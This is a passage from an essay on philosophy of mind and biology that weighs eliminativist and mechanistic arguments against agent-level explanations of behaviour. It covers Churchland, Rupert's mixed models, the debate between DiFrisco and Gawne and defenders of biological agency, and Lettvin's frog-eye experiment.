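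We put in the wires ourselves, so we know that nothing is missing here, whereas with a real animal someone might suspect that the physiologist has missed whatever makes it afraid. The wires, not fear, explain every turn. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble see this as a challenge to their own position. If such a simple agent needs only a mechanistic explanation despite appearances, perhaps no agent needs anything else. They reply that explanations of even the simplest agents should relate them to their environment.

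An eliminativist could add that animals differ from these vehicles only in how much wiring they have, and that it seems implausible that adding any single wire would make talk of fear necessary. But this reasoning is unreliable, because many small additions can together make a difference that no single one makes, as when grains of sand become a heap.

We can also reject "afraid" without rejecting every agent-level description. Fear in an animal involves more than swerving. A frightened rat may freeze or hide, learn to stay away from a place, and stop fleeing from something that proves harmless. A vehicle with two wires does none of this, so it is not afraid, just as many moths near a lamp are not seeking the light. "It avoids light" is a much weaker claim and harder to dismiss. The vehicles show how easily people overinterpret behaviour, but an eliminativist needs a further argument to show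 that "avoids" also adds nothing to the explanation.

### Everyday psychology as a failed theory

Paul Churchland's argument concerns people's beliefs and desires. It starts from the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Wilfrid Sellars in 1956, that our ordinary understanding of minds is something like a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. One of its laws might be that someone who wants X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, will tend to do Y unless something interferes. Folk psychology describes beliefs as having causes and effects, and also as being about something. If folk psychology is a theory, it could turn out to be false, and perhaps nothing has the properties it ascribes to beliefs.

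In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Churchland argued that folk psychology is probably false. He pointed out that it leaves sleep, mental illness, creativity, learning and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball largely unexplained. He also argued that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. It is even applied to less than it once was, since people used to explain the wind and the sea by moods and intentions too.

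Churchland's other complaint was that folk psychology does not fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly support one another, while beliefs and desires have no clear place among them. He thought these problems were signs that scientists will replace folk psychology, as they replaced alchemy, rather than reduce it to neuroscience.

Defenders of folk psychology can reply that it works. We predict all the time that people who want milk will go where they think they can buy it, and we are usually right. Defenders can also say that it was never meant to explain sleep or snowball-throwing. Churchland answers that a theory of the mind that explains nothing about learning or mental illness is at best superficial. But a superficial theory can still be true of what it does cover, so his case depends heavily on the prediction that beliefs will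 find no place in a mature neuroscience.

The standard objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C.D. Broad made an early version of it in 1925, arguing that if mental states do not exist, then people who ascribe them are making a misjudgement, but a misjudgement is itself a mental state. Against Churchland, critics argue that to assert something sincerely is to express a belief, so someone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs must have one.

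Churchland replied with a parody set in a time when most people think that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. Someone denies that there is such a spirit, and a critic answers that the denial refutes itself, because if it were true, the speaker would be dead and the words would be meaningless. The critic assumes the theory in dispute. In the same way, the objection to eliminativism assumes that only someone with beliefs can assert anything. An eliminativist can say that people do something when they speak, and that a better theory will describe it without referring to beliefs.

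This reply answers the charge of contradiction, but eliminativists have not yet explained what it is to assert something, or to be right or wrong, without appealing to beliefs or something much like them. Biologists, by contrast, can now explain what being alive involves without mentioning a vital spirit.

Neither side of this dispute settles whether a moth or a simulated agent seeks anything. The charge of self-refutation does not apply to someone who believes that moths seek nothing, because they can still accept that people have beliefs. Churchland's evidence does not carry over easily either. He complained that folk psychology has stood still, but biologists test and revise their descriptions of what animals do, as Fabian and colleagues did with the idea that insects use a lamp as a compass.

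### Mixed models of behaviour

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Robert Rupert argues that humans have no personal level, the level at which philosophers place beliefs, either as a separate layer of reality or as a self-contained way of explaining behaviour. He does not argue against beliefs themselves. His opponents point out that personal states differ from subpersonal ones, for example because they are conscious or because people act on them for reasons. Rupert answers that such differences do not establish separate levels, since statues and train cars also differ in many ways and nobody concludes that there is a statue level and a train-car level.

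Rupert objects mainly to how philosophers use the distinction. They decide that a question is about the person, then set aside apparently relevant findings because those concern the person's parts. One of his examples is Lisa Miracchi's work on perception. Some philosophers think that someone who sees a waterfall and someone who hallucinates one share a mental state, an experience with the same content. Vision science describes internal states that the two people might share. Miracchi accepts that such states underlie our ability to see, but she does not identify them with experiences, so she denies that they settle whether the two people share an experience. Rupert finds nothing in the science that justifies treating these states as irrelevant.

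This practice rests on what Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, calls the "Received View". On this view, we know from reflection or common sense what people can do, and cognitive scientists then find the machinery that makes it possible. The philosopher Tyler Burge, for instance, holds that we can know without relying on experiments that perceptual states belong to the individual. Rupert replies that cognitive scientists try to explain data such as reaction times, error rates and verbal reports. If a good model of the data includes a person's capacity to perceive, scientists have reason to believe in that capacity, but they do not have to assume it from the start. He reports finding no case in which they rejected a better model of the data for a worse one that agreed with claims about a personal level.

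Rupert's main example of a working model comes from the psychologist Marco Perugini, who published two experiments on attitudes in 2005, one about smoking and one about snacks and junk food. Perugini measured people's explicit attitudes, the ones they avow, partly by questionnaire. He measured their implicit attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, which infers how strongly people associate things from how quickly they sort them into categories. Philosophers would usually place explicit attitudes at the personal level and implicit ones at the subpersonal level. Perugini wanted to know which of these attitudes govern behaviour, both when people deliberate and when they respond spontaneously.

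He compared three ways in which the attitudes might combine. If E is the explicit attitude, I the implicit attitude and B the behaviour, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data, we can write them in simplified form like this:

- Additive: B = a + bE + cI. Each attitude makes its own contribution.
- Double dissociation: B = a + bE for deliberate behaviour, and B = a′ + cI for spontaneous behaviour. Each attitude governs one kind of behaviour.
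- Interactive: B = a + bE + cI + dEI. The effect of each attitude depends on the other.

In the interactive model, raising the implicit attitude I by one unit changes B by c + dE, where E is the explicit attitude. If c is 1 and d is 2, this raises B by 1 in someone whose explicit attitude is 0, and by 3 in someone whose explicit attitude is 1. We therefore need to know the explicit attitude to say how much the implicit one matters.

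The double-dissociation model fitted the snack experiment best, and the interactive model fitted the smoking data best. How much people's implicit attitudes helped predict whether they smoked depended on their explicit attitudes to smoking. Rupert calls such models "mixed" because they combine supposedly personal and subpersonal states. The equations do not assign explicit attitudes (E) and implicit attitudes (I) to different levels. A philosopher who considered only the explicit attitude would also misjudge its effect on smoking.

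The snack result fits the idea of a personal level better, since explicit attitudes alone governed deliberate behaviour. Rupert replies that experimenters can also separate the effects of what people hear from those of what they see, and nobody infers that hearing and vision are on different levels. People also could not have known by introspection that their attitudes would combine in one way for snacks and in another for smoking.

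Mixed models are common elsewhere in science. A model of where an animal species lives may include germs, trees and the weather. Rupert also cites the philosopher William Bechtel on models of the body clock. Modellers who had described a rhythm inside a single cell added equations for signals between cells, without needing to sort the equations into levels.

A model's failure to mention levels is weak evidence against them. Perugini's statistics relate variables but do not specify what kinds of thing the variables measure, so a defender of the personal level can accept the equations and add the levels afterwards. Rupert answers that adding them explains nothing. This is a good answer to a philosopher who uses the personal level to dismiss findings about the brain, but not to someone who sorts variables into levels only for convenience.

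A mixed model also gives no special support to mechanistic explanation, because it can predict behaviour from attitudes without describing the parts of a mechanism or how they are organised. If Rupert is right, "personal" and "subpersonal" explanations both lose their independence. He suggests dropping both words when we talk about humans.

### Understanding, waving and inference

Rupert's critics say that experiments on people presuppose a personal level, because an experimenter has to treat participants as people who understand instructions. Rupert agrees that participants understand instructions, but he expects the best models of understanding to be mixed as well. An experimenter can rely on participants' understanding without assuming that it takes place on a level of its own. Similarly, two friends who arrange to have dinner can predict each other's behaviour from their beliefs and desires,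 whether or not those states are on a different level from the processes that detect edges when they look for the restaurant door.

Another objection is that only reasons can explain some things. A driver who raises an arm may be greeting a friend or signalling a turn. The movement could be the same in both cases, so we seem to need the driver's intention to say which action it was. Rupert thinks a difference in causes is enough to tell the actions apart. When the driver signals, the causes include internal representations of the traffic and the rules of the road, along with the goal of telling other drivers about the turn. When the driver waves, they include a representation of the friend. A mere twitch involves none of these states.

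Brooks and Harvey could not give this reply in the same form, because it keeps internal representations and goals. They wanted to explain behaviour without internal models, while Rupert uses representations freely and denies only that they belong to separate levels.

Some philosophers say that findings about the brain help us understand what people do, even though the two remain distinct. Suppose neuroscientists found brain activity whose steps matched those of a logical inference. On this view, the activity would help explain how someone can draw the inference, but it would not itself be inferring, because only a person infers. Rupert asks what the person's inference involves beyond the matching steps. If it involves nothing more, the personal level duplicates what neuroscience has already described. Otherwise, we need evidence for the addition, and he thinks intuitions about persons do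 not provide it. A closer connection between the two levels also makes it harder to deny that discoveries about one could overturn claims about the other.

### What survives without a personal level

Rupert's argument leaves room for beliefs, desires, conscious experiences and selves, because removing a level does not remove the states that philosophers had placed on it. In Perugini's models, explicit attitudes still help to explain what people do, and Rupert thinks the best models of behaviour will probably include beliefs, desires and conscious states. He compares these states to air pressure. Meteorologists can sometimes isolate its effect on the weather, but this gives us no reason to believe in a separate "pressure level", and rejecting that level gives us no reason to doubt that air pressure exists.

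Whether beliefs survive depends partly on how we define them. If beliefs by definition exist at a personal level, then without that level there are no beliefs. John McDowell requires a belief to have a place in an infinite network of rational connections. Rupert doubts that any state that explains human behaviour meets this condition, but he would rather revise the definition than conclude that nobody believes anything.

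He makes a similar point about animals. He finds it interesting that frogs and people cope skilfully with their surroundings, and he does not object to ecologists and ethologists studying how they do it. He denies only that this skill reveals a level that we can investigate by common sense without examining the causes of behaviour. Science could therefore keep the terms "seeking" and "avoiding" if they help to explain the data.

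Researchers may already need the concept of an agent to describe their data. Rupert says that researchers have to recognise an organism each time they test it, but that this does not commit them to a personal level. Perugini, however, had to record whether people smoked. People can smoke with either hand, sitting or walking, and these different movements all count as smoking because of what the person is doing with a cigarette. An opponent of eliminativism can accept Rupert's account of levels and still ask whether anyone could have collected the data without describing a whole person acting in an environment.

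## The case against agency as an explanation in biology

Biologists argued about agent-level concepts long before anyone simulated an agent. From the 1890s, the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained animal movement as a forced response to stimuli. He argued that when more light falls on one side of an animal, the muscles on its two sides work unequally, and the animal turns until both sides receive the same amount. Braitenberg's vehicles steer in much the same way. The zoologist H. S. Jennings objected that even single-celled organisms behave less uniformly than this. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he described how *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to a surface, responded when grains of dye kept falling on it. It bent away, then reversed the beat of the tiny hairs that draw in water, shrank into its tube, and finally let go and swam off. Because the response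 changed while the stimulus stayed the same, Jennings thought an explanation had to include the state of the whole organism and what it had already done.

*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, which defends agency, draws on the historian Jessica Riskin to place such disputes in a longer history. Since the 17th century, some thinkers have credited the activity of living things to a divine engineer and others to the mechanics of their parts, but neither view treats the organism itself as the source of that activity.

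### The proposal that all organisms are agents

In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh proposed that biologists should study organisms as agents. The science writer Philip Ball reports in his essay *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that they define agency as a living system's ability to help maintain itself and its functioning by adjusting its structures and activities to the conditions it meets. This definition is typical of biology, according to a survey published by the John Templeton Foundation, and it requires neither a mind nor a nervous system, so a bacterium and an oak can both be agents.

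Sultan, Moczek and Walsh thought that biologists who focus on genes do not fully explain how organisms develop their traits, what they inherit and how new traits originate. They offered agency to help fill those gaps. They defined a goal as a state that a system reliably tends to reach or keep "by making adaptive responses across a range of conditions", and wrote that the system as a whole adjusts the activities of its parts as it pursues its goals.

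DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued against this proposal in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025). They read Sultan, Moczek and Walsh as claiming that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain an organism's agency. They challenge anyone who holds such a view to show what the concept explains in biology that existing explanations cannot explain better.

### Too many possible goals

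A biologist who attributes a goal to a beetle needs a way to tell what the goal is. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses persistence and plasticity to identify it. A dung beetle leaving a pile of dung is persistent because it gets away even when obstacles force it to turn back for a while, and plastic because it gets away wherever it starts. Anyone can check for both without knowing what, if anything, goes on in the beetle's mind.

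DiFrisco and Gawne reply that this test counts far too many things as goals. Animals and plants move towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but it would be pointless to call death their goal. Most living things also stay in contact with the ground, but gravity keeps them there, as it does stones. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whom they quote, describes the problem as underdetermination, because the behaviour we observe is compatible with many different goals and we cannot tell from it which attribution is correct. If a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, we might say that this was its goal, but if it dies instead, we could say by the same reasoning that its goal was to die. Because we infer the goal only from what happened in each case, it cannot explain why that happened.

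DiFrisco and Gawne ask how we are supposed to recognise the *adaptive* responses mentioned in the 2022 definition, a word that might seem to exclude dying. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and soon die. They live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. The mating looks self-destructive to a human observer, and biologists can find out whether it is adaptive only by counting offspring. Once they have done that, they can explain the mating by natural selection and no longer need to refer to a goal.

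DiFrisco and Gawne treat mistakes in the same way. Some insects lay their eggs on panes of glass or car bonnets, apparently because they take them for water. From behaviour alone, we could say that the insect's goal is to lay its eggs on anything flat and shiny, and that it has succeeded. DiFrisco and Gawne would say that we call it a mistake because the mechanism evolved when the shiny surfaces that insects encountered were ponds.

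Underdetermination is less damaging than these examples suggest, because biologists can often rule out a proposed goal by experiment. When Fabian and colleagues switched between two lamps, for example, they found evidence against the idea that moths try to keep a light on one side. But the same experiment also ruled out a proposed mechanism, and researchers can then look for the right mechanism inside the moth. DiFrisco and Gawne want something comparable for goals, a detectable feature of the organism other than the outcome of its behaviour. They think only humans clearly provide one, since we can ask people what they are trying to do.

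### Context and influence from the whole

Genetically identical stem cells become different kinds of cell in different tissues. The machinery inside the cells is the same each time, so describing it doesn't explain the difference. DiFrisco and Gawne say that Sultan, Moczek and Walsh took this kind of context sensitivity as a reason to explain the parts by the whole system, and thought that such an explanation was not mechanistic.

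DiFrisco and Gawne widen the mechanism to include the tissue around the stem cell. This tissue sends chemical signals that, together with the machinery inside the cell, explain what the cell becomes. Biologists investigate the signals and the machinery in the same way, by changing one thing and looking for an effect on another.

Sometimes the influence really does run from a whole to its parts. In Couch's example of the nerve cell, the channels change the voltage across the membrane, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. For a single kind of channel, a much simplified version of the standard equations is:

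C · dV/dt = I − g · n · (V − E)

dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n)/τ

V is the voltage, and n is the fraction of channels that are open. C measures how much charge the membrane stores, I is the current an experimenter injects, and g is how easily ions would pass if every channel were open. E is the voltage at which there is no net flow of ions through the channels. n∞(V) is the fraction of channels that would eventually be open if the voltage stayed at V, and τ sets how quickly n approaches that value.

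The first equation describes how the channels affect the cell's voltage, and the second describes how the voltage affects the channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published the full equations in 1952, held the voltage of a squid's nerve fibre at chosen values and measured how easily ions then crossed the membrane. They intervened on a property of the cell and observed its effect on the parts. DiFrisco and Gawne consider all of this mechanistic and think we would gain nothing by saying that the voltage has agency.

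DiFrisco and Gawne argue that biologists can reject the view that molecules explain everything without crediting anything with agency. For example, the stiffness of a tissue affects which genes its cells switch on, and those genes affect the stiffness. Similarly, a bird flies differently in a flock than alone, and biologists explain this by how each bird responds to its neighbours. *Mind Everywhere*, which defends models based on goals, asks whether a theory of "quantum foam" would help anyone design medical treatments. It probably wouldn't, but DiFrisco and Gawne can agree, since they never recommended explaining things by their smallest available parts.

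These examples undermine one argument *for* agency, that mechanisms cannot account for context or a whole's influence on its parts. Someone who thinks organisms are agents for another reason can accept all of them.

### Intervening on a whole organism

DiFrisco and Gawne accept "The antelope runs from the lion to avoid being killed" as a perfectly good description of what an antelope does, but they object when biologists go on to say that the whole organism caused the behaviour. On closer study, the cause often turns out to be only part of the organism. In mammals, daily rhythms of sleep and activity depend largely on one population of nerve cells in the brain, and in yeast a subset of genes and proteins regulates the stages of cell division.

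They also argue that nobody could test the claim that the whole organism is the cause, because an experimenter would have to change the organism as a whole without changing its parts. Destroying, moving or squeezing a yeast cell affects its parts too, and the effects are too general to show why the cell divided or absorbed something. An experiment that finds a specific cause does so by changing a particular part (such as a protein), property (such as temperature) or behaviour (such as foraging).

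The argument works against naming "the organism as a whole" as a cause. It is less effective against goals, because having a goal might be a property of an organism, as temperature is. Changing an animal's temperature also changes its molecules, and DiFrisco and Gawne don't disqualify temperature for that reason. They would say that temperature, unlike a goal, can be measured. That reply returns to their claim that one can't tell from an organism's behaviour which goal it has.

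### Healing wounds and digesting lactose

Current biology explains how a cut heals as a sequence of events, without treating the organism as an agent with the goal of healing its wounds. Damaged tissue releases signals, the blood clots, and the area becomes inflamed. Cells then multiply, new skin closes the gap, and the tissue underneath gradually reorganises. Many signalling molecules control the passage from one stage to the next, some by speeding up the process that produced them and others by slowing it down.

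DiFrisco and Gawne object to the first answer on several grounds. An experimenter can block a signalling molecule and see whether the cut still heals, but can't take away the organism's agency to run the same test. Nobody can measure the goal of healing before healing happens. We also can't use the goal to predict when healing will go wrong, as it does when a tumour forms, or to explain why. DiFrisco and Gawne use natural selection to explain why the signals are so well adjusted to closing wounds. Animals whose wounds closed properly were more likely to survive and reproduce.

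A defender of agency could reply that the goal explains why we group events such as clotting and inflammation together as *healing*, and that it isn't meant to replace them as an explanation. Inflammation and cell division also occur in tumours, but healing differs because it restores the skin. However, selection can also explain the grouping, since animals benefited from having their skin restored.

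Their other main example is about choice. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on glucose or lactose, and digests lactose using a cluster of genes called the lac operon. One protein, the lac repressor, keeps these genes switched off when there is no lactose, and another helps switch them on when glucose is scarce. The genes are therefore fully active only when lactose is present and glucose is low. We could say that the bacterium chooses its food and prefers glucose.

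DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to call this multistability, which means that a system has more than one state in which it can settle. A switch that responds to two sugars need not be multistable, since it might have exactly one response to each combination. The second stable state comes from feedback. One of the operon's genes makes a protein that carries lactose into the cell, and lactose inside the cell keeps the genes on. If x is the amount of this carrier protein, and we choose the numbers only for illustration, we can write:

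dx/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x

The first term is the rate at which the cell makes the protein, and the second is the rate at which the protein is lost. These rates are equal at x = 0, x = 0.5 and x = 2. Suppose two bacteria are in identical surroundings, one with x = 0.4 and the other with x = 0.6. The first makes protein at a rate of 0.345 and loses it at 0.4, so x falls to 0 and the genes stay off. The second makes it at 0.662 and loses it at 0.6, so x rises to 2 and the genes stay on. If lactose becomes scarcer and the coefficient of 2.5 drops below 2, the upper state disappears and x falls to 0 in both bacteria.

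Someone watching these two bacteria might say that they made different decisions. In the equation, the difference comes from where each began. Beer and Williams found something similar in the agent that compared the sizes of two objects. Late in a trial, the agent's network could settle in either of two states.

Systems that are not alive can be multistable too. A thin layer of liquid heated from below forms a regular pattern of circulating cells, and some chemical mixtures switch between patterns. DiFrisco and Gawne think that if the lac operon is a sign of agency, it is hard to see why these patterns are not. The obvious reply is that the switch helps to feed the bacterium, while the liquid does not benefit from its pattern. DiFrisco and Gawne would agree, and explain the difference by how the switch evolved. So multistability does not replace choice on its own, because natural selection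 is also needed to explain why the bacterium's two states suit its food supply.

### Natural selection in place of goals

Throughout their paper, DiFrisco and Gawne use mechanisms to explain how an organism behaves and natural selection to explain why the behaviour is suited to some end. Their argument therefore does not support the view that mechanistic explanation alone can replace agent-level concepts. In Tinbergen's terms, they keep the question of function but deny that it has anything to do with the organism's own aims.

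DiFrisco and Gawne distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. The biological kind is adaptation, and an organism's "goals" in this sense are outcomes that raise its fitness (including the reproduction of its relatives), such as finding a mate or fighting off an infection. The cognitive kind depends on representing a goal in the mind. People can invent goals unrelated to fitness, as they do in sports and other games. DiFrisco and Gawne accept agency in humans and possibly in other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates. They think a further kind of agency, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, has nothing left to explain.

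Some biologists argue that human agency must have evolved gradually, so bacteria probably have a little of it. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly, only less well, which would be a strange account of how flight evolved. The comparison shows that gradual evolution doesn't require bacteria to have any agency, although it can't show that they have none. That depends on whether agency is more like flying, which began at some point, or like sensing light, which simple organisms can also do.

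DiFrisco and Gawne also offer a psychological explanation of why agency seems plausible. In a film made by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in 1944, two triangles and a circle move around a box, and most viewers say that one shape is chasing or helping another. People also tend to see purposes in nature when they have to answer quickly. In 2020, experimenters asked participants to judge statements such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". Some who rejected these statements when they had time to think accepted them when they had about three seconds. DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge that such findings do not rule out that organisms are agents, since a tendency to see agents everywhere will also produce some correct answers.

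Of the three kinds of elimination, DiFrisco and Gawne mainly argue for redundancy, the claim that agency explains nothing more about most organisms once we know the mechanisms and the history of selection. They infer that experimental biologists should stop using the term. They sometimes go further and call agency an empty concept, which suggests that bacteria and ferns are not agents. But their arguments about wounds and lactose would not show this, since a redundant explanation can still refer to something real.

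Their treatment of goals is closer to a reduction. They identify biological goal-directedness with adaptation, which keeps the concept and explains what it refers to, as physicists did with light. They also still write that animals forage and find mates. A scientist could accept nearly all of their paper and still say that moths avoid bats, as long as "avoid" describes the behaviour to be explained and not its cause.

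### Ball's reply

Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, objects that critics of agency define their target too broadly. He agrees that some writers treat agency as something that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain, and that this claim would need strong evidence. But he and others hold that agency is a real property of organisms, produced by molecular, physiological and evolutionary processes. Similarly, ice melts because the motion of its molecules overwhelms the bonds between them, which doesn't mean that melting isn't real.

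DiFrisco and Gawne partly anticipated this complaint. They list five other conceptions of agency and say that their criticisms apply only to the one they defined. One of the five counts a free-living cell as an agent because its parts maintain one another. But their summary states, without that restriction, that agency is not an empirically meaningful property, and Ball has reason to object to that.

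Ball says that DiFrisco and Gawne's main mistake is a category error. They treat agency as a theory that competes with mechanistic explanations, whereas he thinks it is a phenomenon that mechanisms explain, like photosynthesis. It would be odd to ask what photosynthesis explains that light absorption and electron transfer do not. DiFrisco and Gawne agree that goal-directed behaviour is something for biologists to explain, but they and Ball disagree about whether "agency" refers to a single phenomenon. Biologists know which reactions make up photosynthesis and can measure the oxygen that plants release. Ball has no such measure of agency. His comparisons show that something with a mechanism can be real, but they leave open whether phages, hares and people have agency in common.

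Ball objects that the appeal to natural selection explains too little. Selection gave animals eyes, but nobody would explain vision without mentioning optics or the brain. Similarly, we can't predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare just from knowing that foxes evolved to hunt hares. The fox may not be hungry enough, it may have cubs to look after, or the chase may look hopeless. If it does give chase, we can't predict from selection which way the hare will turn. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals combine such considerations and settle conflicts between them.

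DiFrisco and Gawne never claimed that selection could do this alone, and would look for mechanisms in the fox's brain. Ball looks there too, but he expects those mechanisms to have something general in common with the ones that guide much simpler organisms. So far he has only described what a theory of these common features would have to cover. Foxes may not be the best test, because DiFrisco and Gawne allow that other animals with complex nervous systems may have cognition, although Ball says they reserve it for humans.

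The dispute is sharper for organisms without a nervous system. Ball says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium as a fox pursues a hare, though by simpler means. This is a poor example, because phages cannot propel themselves and reach bacteria by drifting into them. White blood cells, which he mentions elsewhere, would be a better example because they crawl after bacteria. Ball also points out that Heider and Simmel planned the movements in their film to suggest a story. Viewers who see purpose in the film are therefore right, unless they attribute that purpose to the triangles.

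Ball also argues that there can be errors only where there are goals, and biologists say that cells correct errors when they copy DNA. A miscopied letter is just another molecule unless we suppose that the copying was meant to preserve the sequence. DiFrisco and Gawne can accept that cells make errors and say that selection sets the standard for what counts as one, because cells that copied accurately left more descendants. Ball himself says that "evolution introduces goals". The two sides disagree about whether the goal then belongs to the living cell or whether talk of a goal only refers to its ancestors' success.

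### Exchanges in 2026

Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. She said there is nothing "spooky" about agency, which results from natural processes and involves neither conscious desire nor intention. She regards its widespread existence as a hypothesis that biologists can test. This answers the charge of mysticism but makes the charge of redundancy more pressing, because if agency results from ordinary processes, her critics can ask what we learn by mentioning agency as well.

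DiFrisco told the magazine that talk of an organism's decisions is shorthand for a mechanism that may operate on several scales at once. Okasha was also doubtful, saying that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have always known about.

Ball's essay mentions cases in which what organisms do affects how they evolve. If some animals in a population start eating a new plant, individuals that digest it well may leave more offspring, and the population changes. No gene made the animals try that particular plant. Biologists call this behavioural drive, and Ball concludes from it that evolutionary theory already includes agency. The theory does include behaviour as a cause of evolutionary change, but to show that it includes agency in any stronger sense, Ball would have to show that the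 animals' goals explain something that their flexible behaviour does not.

Some defenders of agency accept that their case is incomplete. For the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, "a really key question" is what the concept offers that scientists cannot get without it. His colleague Henry Potter wants ways to measure different dimensions of agency. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, likewise requires a scientifically respectable account of agency to show that the concept is indispensable for explanation.

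Bourrat and Barron take a middle position in their May 2026 paper. They agree with DiFrisco and Gawne that biology has no place for goals that physics and chemistry could not explain even in principle. They keep goals as a shorthand and a source of hypotheses, but warn that this use can mislead. For example, biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, which obscured a more complicated situation in which the workers collectively control her.

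They propose a thought experiment to decide which things are candidates for having goals. A thing is a candidate if it can keep itself going and reproduce after being moved somewhere else in its normal environment. Most organisms pass, and so do many single cells and whole bee colonies. A human gene fails because the cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA, and a heart fails unless a surgeon reconnects it. The test would exclude DiFrisco and Gawne's heated liquid if its pattern could not survive being moved around the laboratory. It would also exclude the lac operon, but not the bacterium that contains it.

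Whether something passes the test depends on what we count as its normal environment. Some stretches of DNA can copy themselves to new places in the genome only if other such stretches supply the necessary proteins, so they pass the test only in cells that contain those proteins. Bourrat and Barron define a thing's normal environment as whatever it typically exchanges material, energy or information with while it functions. They admit that deciding which conditions are relevant is somewhat arbitrary.

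## The reply that causes are picked out through their relevance to the agent

Anyone who explains behaviour by mechanisms has to decide which features of an organism's surroundings are relevant. A pond contains leaves, ripples, shadows, pebbles and flies, and no explanation of why a frog's tongue shot out could mention all of them. A physiologist starts with the fly. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble think she can do this only because she already understands the frog as an animal that catches flies. If so, her explanation relies on the concepts that eliminativists want to drop.

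Noble and de Pinedo had already concluded in *Mechanistic and ecological explanations in agent-based models of cognition* (2004) that mechanistic explanations "cannot stand alone". Their later article supports this with a charge of circularity.

### The argument from circularity

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble give the core of the argument in one sentence, which they consider close to a truism. In steps, it runs like this:

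1. To explain an agent's behaviour mechanistically, we have to pick out some features of its environment as relevant and ignore the rest.
2. We can pick out the relevant features only by using agent-level concepts, such as what the agent seeks or avoids.
3. So mechanistic explanations of behaviour depend on agent-level concepts.
4. If an explanation depends on a concept, it is circular to reduce the concept to that explanation.
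5. So we cannot reduce agent-level concepts to mechanistic explanations.

They draw two separate conclusions: that mechanistic explanations of what agents do unavoidably use agent-level concepts (step 3), and that nobody can reduce the agent level to the subagent level (step 5).

Step 5 alone would not trouble an eliminativist. Nobody can reduce the plot of a novel to the chemistry of its ink, but chemists can study the ink without knowing the plot. An eliminativist could likewise study nerve cells without mentioning seeking or avoiding. But if step 3 is true, anyone who drops agent-level concepts also loses the mechanistic explanations of behaviour.

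De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble also accuse some cognitive scientists of another kind of circular reasoning. Researchers often describe brain states as having content, meaning that they are about something, such as an edge on the left. In de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's view, a brain state has content only because it helps a whole animal deal with its surroundings. Someone who relies on the animal's content to ascribe content to its brain, and then uses the brain's content to explain the animal's, has explained nothing. This is a fair objection to theories that do both, but it does not apply to Beer, who ascribed no content to his agent's neurons.

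### What the frog's eye detects

The example of the frog goes back to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded signals from single fibres of the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain. Earlier physiologists had tested such fibres by switching small spots of light on and off. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the laws found this way were true but misleading, so they showed the frog as many kinds of things as they could, including things it would eat, things it would flee from, and geometrical figures.

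The frog faced the inside of a metal hemisphere 14 inches across, on which one degree of its view covered about 3 millimetres. The experimenters slid objects over the inner surface with a magnet held outside. For each fibre, Lettvin and colleagues looked for the stimulus that excited it most, then varied everything else about the stimulus to find out which feature mattered. They found four main kinds of fibre, each of which monitors a small patch of the frog's view:

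| Fibre | What makes it fire | Width of its patch |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge, moving or still | About 2° |
| Convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved edge or a corner | Somewhat larger, for example 7° |
| Moving-edge detector | Any edge, as long as it moves | About 12° |
| Dimming detector | A fall in brightness | About 15° |

Lettvin and colleagues thought the convexity detectors were the most remarkable. When they moved a dark square 8° wide across a 7° patch, the fibre responded if a corner came first, but not if a straight edge did. The fibre did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not at all when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

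Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name suits how frogs feed, since a frog will starve among food that does not move but will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect. They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Someone who can see the same sky can work out his code, but could not do so by flashing lights at him.

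The experiment makes step 2 plausible. The team chose their stimuli partly by what matters to a frog, and found fibres that hardly respond to anything lighter than its background, so spots of light would probably not have revealed what these fibres do. But the team had also set out to record from very thin fibres, and all the convexity detectors are thin, so the choice of stimuli only partly explains the discovery. The team also described what excites these fibres in terms of size, darkness, curvature and movement, without mentioning food, and they established this largely with discs and squares.

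### How the frog gets into the act

McDowell discusses this experiment in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). He starts from Lettvin and colleagues' title, in which the eye tells the brain something. This is a transaction between two parts of the frog, and nobody has yet told the frog anything. Dennett had approved of saying instead that the eye tells the *frog*. McDowell replies that in this metaphor the parts talk to one another and not to the animal, so we still have to ask how the frog comes to be involved.

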